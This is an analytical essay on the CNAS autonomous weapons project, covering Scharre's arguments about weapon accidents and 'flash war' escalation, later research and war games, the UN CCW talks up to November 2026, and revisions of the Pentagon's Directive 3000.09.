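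Machines can do the steering, often better than people. Scharre wanted people to keep the other two jobs. His example was C-RAM, an American system that protects bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its radars track the incoming round, and its software marks off a zone around each friendly aircraft where it will not fire. An operator then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, and presses a button to authorise the shot. In Perrow's terms, this pause loosens the coupling, so that one error cannot lead straight to the next.

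The Patriots had people in the loop too, but Scharre argued that those people regained control quickly and stopped two accidents from becoming many. He thought a fully autonomous Patriot could well have repeated the Tornado mistake. The day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar.

Scharre's reply is plausible, although it depends on comparison with a hypothetical Patriot. It is also a better argument for supervision than for human approval of each shot. An operator approved the attack on the Tornado, so requiring approval did not prevent it. The batteries were put on standby afterwards, which a supervisor could have done without approving every shot. Scharre wrote that humans were in the loop both times, but by his own account the second battery was in auto-fire mode, which the project would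 normally class as supervised autonomy. He did accept that a human who trusts the machine too much is in the loop "in name only", and he asked for training that makes operators use their judgement.

Scharre's comparison with chess is now outdated. After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov started a form of chess in which people play with a computer's help. In 2016 Scharre wrote that these teams of human and computer, known as centaurs, played better than humans or computers alone. He added in a footnote that the human was already no help with only 30 to 60 seconds for a move, and that this time limit would probably rise until humans added nothing at all. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner can rarely improve on their moves, even with days to think.

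So a human and a machine together do not always choose better than a machine alone. There is still a case for a fail-safe, because a chess program never meets a situation outside the rules of chess, while the Patriot crews had to deal with interference that nobody had planned for. But Scharre's footnote weakens his argument, because it compares fast chess to defence against a mass missile attack, where a human may be too slow to help.

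### From accidents to escalation

The same weapons are more dangerous between rivals who are not yet at war. Launching a Harpy is a decision to use force, because it cannot come back. Commanders can send a recoverable drone on patrol without making that decision, and in a tense area they might prefer an autonomous one because it puts no crew at risk and can react even if the rival jams its radio. If it finds a radar that matches its instructions, it could attack a legitimate military target when nobody wanted to start a fight.

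This is Scharre's most convincing route to escalation because it requires neither a malfunction nor an enemy robot. It can happen when a state lets a machine choose targets before its leaders have decided to go to war. States can avoid it by not sending armed and activated drones on patrol in a crisis, though Scharre thought it "entirely plausible" that some would send them.

Scharre also considered what an uncrewed vehicle should do if it loses contact with its operators. It could be allowed to attack only targets a human had already approved, to defend itself as well, or to attack any target it found. He thought limited self-defence might be justified. But two rival drones, both cut off by jamming and allowed to shoot back, could each mistake the other's manoeuvre for an attack.

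He called the extreme case a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. American regulators found that an automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally take hours to sell, and that high-speed trading programs had then reacted to the sale and to one another. Other researchers disputed this account, and in 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, but most analyses found that automated trading made the fall worse. Exchanges now have automatic "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices drop too fast, and more than 1,000 of them went off on one day in August 2015.

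Scharre argued that rival armies, like rival traders, hide their algorithms, so nobody can test in advance how the two sides' systems will interact. Competition also pushes both sides to make their systems too fast for people to intervene, and in war no outside authority can halt the fighting. That last point is sound, but weapons differ from trading programs in a way he did not discuss. Every trade immediately changes a price that all the other programs can see, while weapons must be within range of one another and soon use up their ammunition. A clash between two groups of drones might therefore end by itself, leaving the governments to decide what to do next. The risk of escalation would then depend more on how quickly they had to decide than on how quickly the drones fired.

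Scharre illustrated the value of that decision with an incident at a Soviet early-warning station. On 26 September 1983, the station's computers reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right, because sunlight on clouds had triggered the satellite warning. Scharre wrote that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do".

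The incident shows what human judgement can add in a situation that is new to the machine. It is weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, since the Soviet system only gave warnings and Petrov's superiors would still have had to order an attack. A human was also in the loop when the Patriot fired at the Tornado, but the operator believed the machine and approved the shot.

In the project's April 2015 primer, Scharre and colleagues warned of the equivalent of a flash crash between armies and suggested "human circuit breakers", but added that automated air and missile defences could make a crisis safer. A rival has less reason to try a surprise attack that is likely to fail. This argument is persuasive for defending a ship or an air base, but less so for a shield against nuclear missiles, because a country that feels safe from retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Such fears lay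 behind the Cold War limits on missile defence.

### What later research found

Supporters of a ban soon took up the safety argument. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, cited the danger of fratricide at speeds beyond human intervention as a reason for armies themselves to keep people in the decision chain. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagined a crisis in which two swarms of drones operate close together, and each must react to signs of attack within a split second or risk being destroyed. A glint of sunlight or a sudden turn, misread as an attack, could then start a battle.

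They argued that this was more than theory, because algorithms already run out of control in civilian life. In April 2011, for example, two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. But this is also an analogy, and a more distant one than the flash crash. They added a stronger argument about deliberate attack. Swarms could be cheap, risk no soldiers' lives and be very hard to defend against, all of which favours whoever strikes first. This argument doesn't rely on an analogy, although much of it would apply equally to swarms under remote control.

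Other researchers also had to reason without direct evidence. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, acknowledged the lack of historical data and built five crisis scenarios instead. He argued convincingly that testing will not remove the danger, because an enemy can outwit a perfectly predictable weapon and armies will therefore want theirs to be somewhat unpredictable. *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a talk on the argument Horowitz published in 2019, relied on security theory and military history. Scharre's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous weapons and stability* (2020), covered more than 50 military and cyber systems in use or development. He concluded that widespread use of fully autonomous weapons would be new in war, and that researchers had largely neglected the effects on stability. A survey of systems can support the first conclusion, but it cannot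 show how two rivals' weapons would behave towards each other.

War games come closer to testing this concern. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report from the think tank RAND, describes a game in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The players also changed their machines' autonomy settings to show resolve, so giving up some control became a threat in itself. Scharre had worried mainly about leaders losing control by accident, but these players risked it on purpose. However, this was one exploratory game, and people rather than real weapons software produced its crisis. It shows that experienced planners should take the danger seriously, but not how likely it is.

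The experiment in *Algorithmic Stability*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, had a stricter design. In early 2023 CSIS ran crisis games with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security. It randomly assigned them to two groups and gave both the same crisis between two invented nuclear powers. Only one group knew how far the rival had adopted AI. In the opening round each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, and the two groups' choices did not differ significantly. Over 60 per cent of each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves.

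CSIS took this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the experiment cannot support that conclusion. With so few players, it could have missed even a fairly large difference. More importantly, the games varied what people knew about a rival's AI, and the rival's moves were fixed in advance, so no autonomous weapon could surprise either side. CSIS complained that nobody had tested the hypotheses about flash wars, but its own games did not test them either.

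Horowitz, one of the project's founders, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that there was still no empirical evidence to decide between those who expect AI to make nuclear crises more dangerous and those who do not. His subject was nuclear forces rather than autonomous weapons in general. He expected states to take fewer risks with AI the more confident they were that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. He also thought that faster detection of a launch might give leaders more time to think.

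Horowitz also set out the case against the pessimists, noting that many of their scenarios require armies to act against their own interests. Leaders want to control escalation, he argued, and "militaries want their systems to work". That is a fair reply to scenarios in which a government hands its nuclear warning system to a machine, but it is less reassuring about ordinary weapons. The US Army wanted the Patriot to work too, yet the fault in its system for identifying friendly aircraft had appeared in many training exercises before the war, and nobody had properly fixed it.

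## What became of its ideas in the ban debate, Army of None and US policy?

The project's researchers credited campaigners with putting autonomous weapons on the diplomatic agenda, but they thought it was too early for a treaty because nobody could yet say which weapons it would cover. At the end of 2026, governments still had no treaty or agreed definition. Some of the project's ideas spread further in Scharre's book *Army of None* and in the Pentagon, although several had originally come from the Pentagon.

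### Define first or ban first?

Human Rights Watch saw more danger in waiting. An army that has bought a weapon and built its plans around it rarely gives it up, so states can agree on a ban most easily before any of them has much to lose. Campaigners often cited the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapons had spread. In 2016, Sauer made a similar case for acting early.

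Campaigners also denied that a definition had to come first, and the history of the cluster bomb treaty supports them. Governments began work on it in 2007 and argued over the definition until the final conference in Dublin in May 2008. They finally exempted weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, provided that each submunition is heavy, seeks a single target and can disable itself. But the delegates in Dublin all knew what a cluster bomb was and were arguing about exceptions, whereas experts on autonomous weapons could not agree whether the Harpy belonged in the category at all. Scharre and Horowitz were right that a ban's effect would depend on its definition, but that is a reason to negotiate a definition rather than wait for one.

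The two sides also drew different lessons from the same risk argument. Scharre wanted armies to keep a human fail-safe, while Sauer thought the danger of fratricide gave armies a reason to support a ban. Fratricide alone does not require a treaty, because an army that keeps people in the loop protects its own aircraft whatever its rivals do. But two countries' systems would cause a flash war together, and a country that slowed its own weapons might lose. The project's argument about stability therefore supports international rules better than its argument about accidents does, though the rules need not amount to a ban.

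### Army of None

*Army of None*, which Scharre published in April 2018, is the longest work to grow out of the project. It opens with Stanislav Petrov at his early-warning station and returns to the Patriot shootdowns, the Harpy and the stock market's flash crash. Its argument about risk is essentially the same as in 2016, but Scharre added extensive reporting, including interviews with roboticists, campaigners and managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Bill Gates named it one of his five favourite books of the year and praised it for explaining both the advantages and the dangers of autonomous weapons.

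Some of the reporting improves the argument. Scharre compared the Patriot with Aegis, the navy's air-defence system, whose crews put much more effort into deciding beforehand what the automation may do. He took this as evidence that a disciplined service could run a highly automated weapon fairly safely. But people who are there to catch a weapon's errors can introduce the same kind of error themselves. In 1988 an Aegis cruiser, the *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Members of the crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's computers had correctly tracked it climbing.

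Scharre also told a story from his service as an Army Ranger in Afghanistan. A girl of about five or six, herding some goats, walked a long loop around his team's hiding place while reporting the soldiers' position to Taliban fighters. Scouting for the enemy arguably made her a lawful target, yet none of the soldiers considered shooting her. The story supports the 2015 primer's point about mercy, because a machine that applied the laws of war perfectly might have killed her.

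The book's most useful addition is a history of attempts to ban weapons, from the medieval church's decree against the crossbow to the landmine treaty. Scharre concluded that a ban's chances depend mainly on how horrible the weapon seems, how useful it is and how many countries have to cooperate. He also argued that simple rules last longer than complicated ones. He cited the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that everyone understands a rule against using any gas, whereas a rule allowing some gas leads to arguments about how much and where. Britain and Germany did not use gas against each other's troops in the Second World War, but their early restraint about bombing cities collapsed.

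A general ban on autonomous weapons does badly on these tests. The weapons could be very useful, many countries could build them, and the difference between a legal weapon and an illegal one might lie in software that no inspector sees. Scharre therefore suggested that states could ban only autonomous weapons that target people, agree on "rules of the road" for the rest, or adopt a general principle about human judgement in war. He thought a ban on weapons that target people was more likely to succeed than a general one. Armies need a machine's speed more against missiles than against people on foot, and many people find the idea of machines hunting humans especially repellent.

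The war in Ukraine has weakened the first of those reasons. Small drones now chase individual soldiers there, and jamming gives both armies a motive to let a drone finish an attack without its operator. The moral reason has held up better. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those with unpredictable effects. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted nearly the same two prohibitions. Scharre's book deserves little credit for this, since campaigners had objected to machines killing people from the beginning.

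Scharre has continued to prefer narrow rules. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, a February 2024 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he argued for limited agreements of this kind because he did not expect the major powers to accept a comprehensive ban. His position is more definite than the project's in 2015, which was mostly that states should keep talking.

### The UN talks after 2017

The CCW's expert group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons. The principles are not binding, and the convention's 2021 review conference could not agree to negotiate anything stronger. Supporters of a treaty then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4, and one more in each of the next two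 years. The United States voted for the first two and against the third.

Meanwhile the expert group was drafting a text that could become the basis of an agreement. By 2025 the draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Delegates therefore did not follow CNAS on the central question of definition. Their draft, like the Pentagon's directive and Gubrud's proposals, defined the weapon by what it can do rather than by what its owners intend.

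In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft good enough to negotiate from. A year later, the group met for the last time before the next review conference. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that diplomats doubted they would get an agreement. The group did adopt a report, but Løvold (2026) wrote in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that it was heavily diluted. Magnus Løvold followed the talks closely and works for Lex International, which wants a treaty.

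The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on new rules. On the first day Russia objected to the agenda. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reported that the United States then proposed five years of discussion about voluntary guidelines.

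Most governments at the meeting wanted more than that. Halfway through the week, the Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). It also gives a figure of 130, but that must include countries outside the convention, which has only 128 members.

Løvold recorded how the text was weakened. At the start of the week, the main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the text still included a commitment to negotiate "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words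 and to "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three. The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that the deal leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The Swiss chair called it a significant achievement for a divided world, and a diplomat from a country that wanted new law said it "could have been much worse". Both judgements are fair up to a point. The members have agreed what to produce and by when, which they had not managed in 2021, but any one of them can still stop it from becoming law.

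Løvold concluded that governments serious about a treaty would have to pursue it outside the CCW, and Farge found observers and former military officials who thought states should prepare for that. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans also left the CCW and wrote their own treaties, but the United States and Russia have joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might stigmatise machines that target people, and it could bind many countries that might otherwise buy them. It would do little about a flash war, which is most dangerous between the powers that would stay outside the treaty. The CCW drafts that Løvold quoted don't deal with stability either. They concern existing humanitarian law and how far to add to it. In 2015 the project asked delegates to take up stability, which still has no obvious place in the talks.

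### Did it change the Pentagon's directive?

The project's influence on US policy is easy to overstate, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 addressed the risk of failures before the project began. The 2012 version aimed "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted that November. It listed causes including human error, malfunctions, lost communications, faulty code and enemy cyberattacks. Scharre's 2016 study examined many of the same causes, concentrated on the consequences, and developed the reasoning much further.

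The project's ideas had their best chance to influence the directive in 2022, when the Pentagon gave Horowitz the job of updating it, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. He was by then the director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. The revision appeared on 25 January 2023. Horowitz told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense reported, and that the aim was to make the language clearer to people inside and outside the Pentagon.

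The definitions support his view. The 2023 text still defines autonomous weapons by capability and semi-autonomous ones by intent, the mismatch that Scharre and Horowitz had tried to remove in 2015. The main change is that "human operator" has become "operator". Horowitz led the rewrite but did not include his own correction, which was the project's most distinctive piece of drafting. Perhaps he no longer thought it necessary, or could not persuade other offices.

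The table compares the rules for approving weapons.

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Senior review | Three officials, before development and again before fielding | Three officials at each stage, with a new working group to support them |
| Supervised defences exempt from review | Those protecting bases and vehicles with people in them | Also those protecting deployed drones and other uncrewed craft |
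| Limits on an attack | Must finish within the time the commander intends, or stop or ask for instructions | Must also stay within the intended area and other operating limits |
| Artificial intelligence | No separate requirements | Must follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI |

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) highlighted the working group. The new limit on area matters more to the project's argument, because how far a failing weapon can travel partly determines how much damage it can do. The new exemption for weapons that defend drones is less reassuring, because it lets them skip the senior review. It still requires an operator to supervise them, so it does not permit the clash Scharre feared between drones cut off by jamming.

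Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are or whether they have ever stopped a dangerous weapon. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

Horowitz's work on the revision is well documented, and it gave a founder of the project real authority over the policy. That does not necessarily mean the revision carried out the project's programme, because most of the wording that the directive shares with the CNAS papers was already in the 2012 version, and Scharre had helped to write it.

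### Agreements short of a treaty

*AI and International Stability*, which Horowitz and Scharre wrote for CNAS in January 2021, more clearly continued the project's work on stability. They looked for steps that rivals could take without agreeing to give up any weapons. Their most developed idea was an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 US-Soviet agreement to stop provocations between the two countries' warships and aircraft at sea. Governments would agree in advance how uncrewed craft should behave near each other, and would have a channel for complaints when something went wrong. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested keeping autonomous systems out of some areas and keeping humans in control of nuclear launches.

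An incidents agreement suits the problem better than a ban does. It requires no definition of an autonomous weapon, because it governs conduct that the other side can observe. But it can only cover foreseeable encounters, while Scharre himself stresses accidents that nobody foresees. Rival powers do not seem to have made such an agreement on autonomous weapons.

The closest thing to a result is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023, while Horowitz was at the Pentagon. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, committing to test their systems, train their users, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. These commitments resemble the project's 2015 requirements of sound design, testing and training, but they are just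 as close to Directive 3000.09. The declaration is voluntary, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it, so it does not yet bring together the rivals whose systems might clash.

The first version of the declaration also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the State Department left this out of the version that other countries endorsed. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. CNAS had recommended such a commitment and had received money for unofficial talks on the subject. Many other experts had recommended it too, and neither government attributed the agreement to CNAS.

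### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The Trump administration has reopened Directive 3000.09. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

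The memorandum still provides for human control. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it. But it also criticizes "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. In a letter to Hegseth a week later, the Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might trigger such an incident to get an ally to close its bases to American forces. Scharre had treated manipulation by an enemy mainly as a cause of accidents, and Gallego added a political motive for it.

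The deadline fell in early September. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new directive, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. Its meaning is still disputed. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) wrote that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Scharre had complained in 2015. A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". In the usual sense of the phrase, that is wrong, because the directive sets out how to approve weapons that choose their own targets.

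The Pentagon's organisation is changing faster than its rules. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring military drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

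Congress may preserve more of the 2023 policy than the Pentagon does. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Liang reported that the bill also requires human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and a register of failures and near misses. The register would address the difficulty of finding rare faults by testing, which Scharre had described at length. The House committee's version is vaguer and leaves more to the Pentagon.

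Horowitz, now out of government, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the rewrite because he trusted the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. He still wanted Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law. His confidence depends on someone finding faults before weapons reach the troops. The Senate bill would give much of that work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, but the department's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
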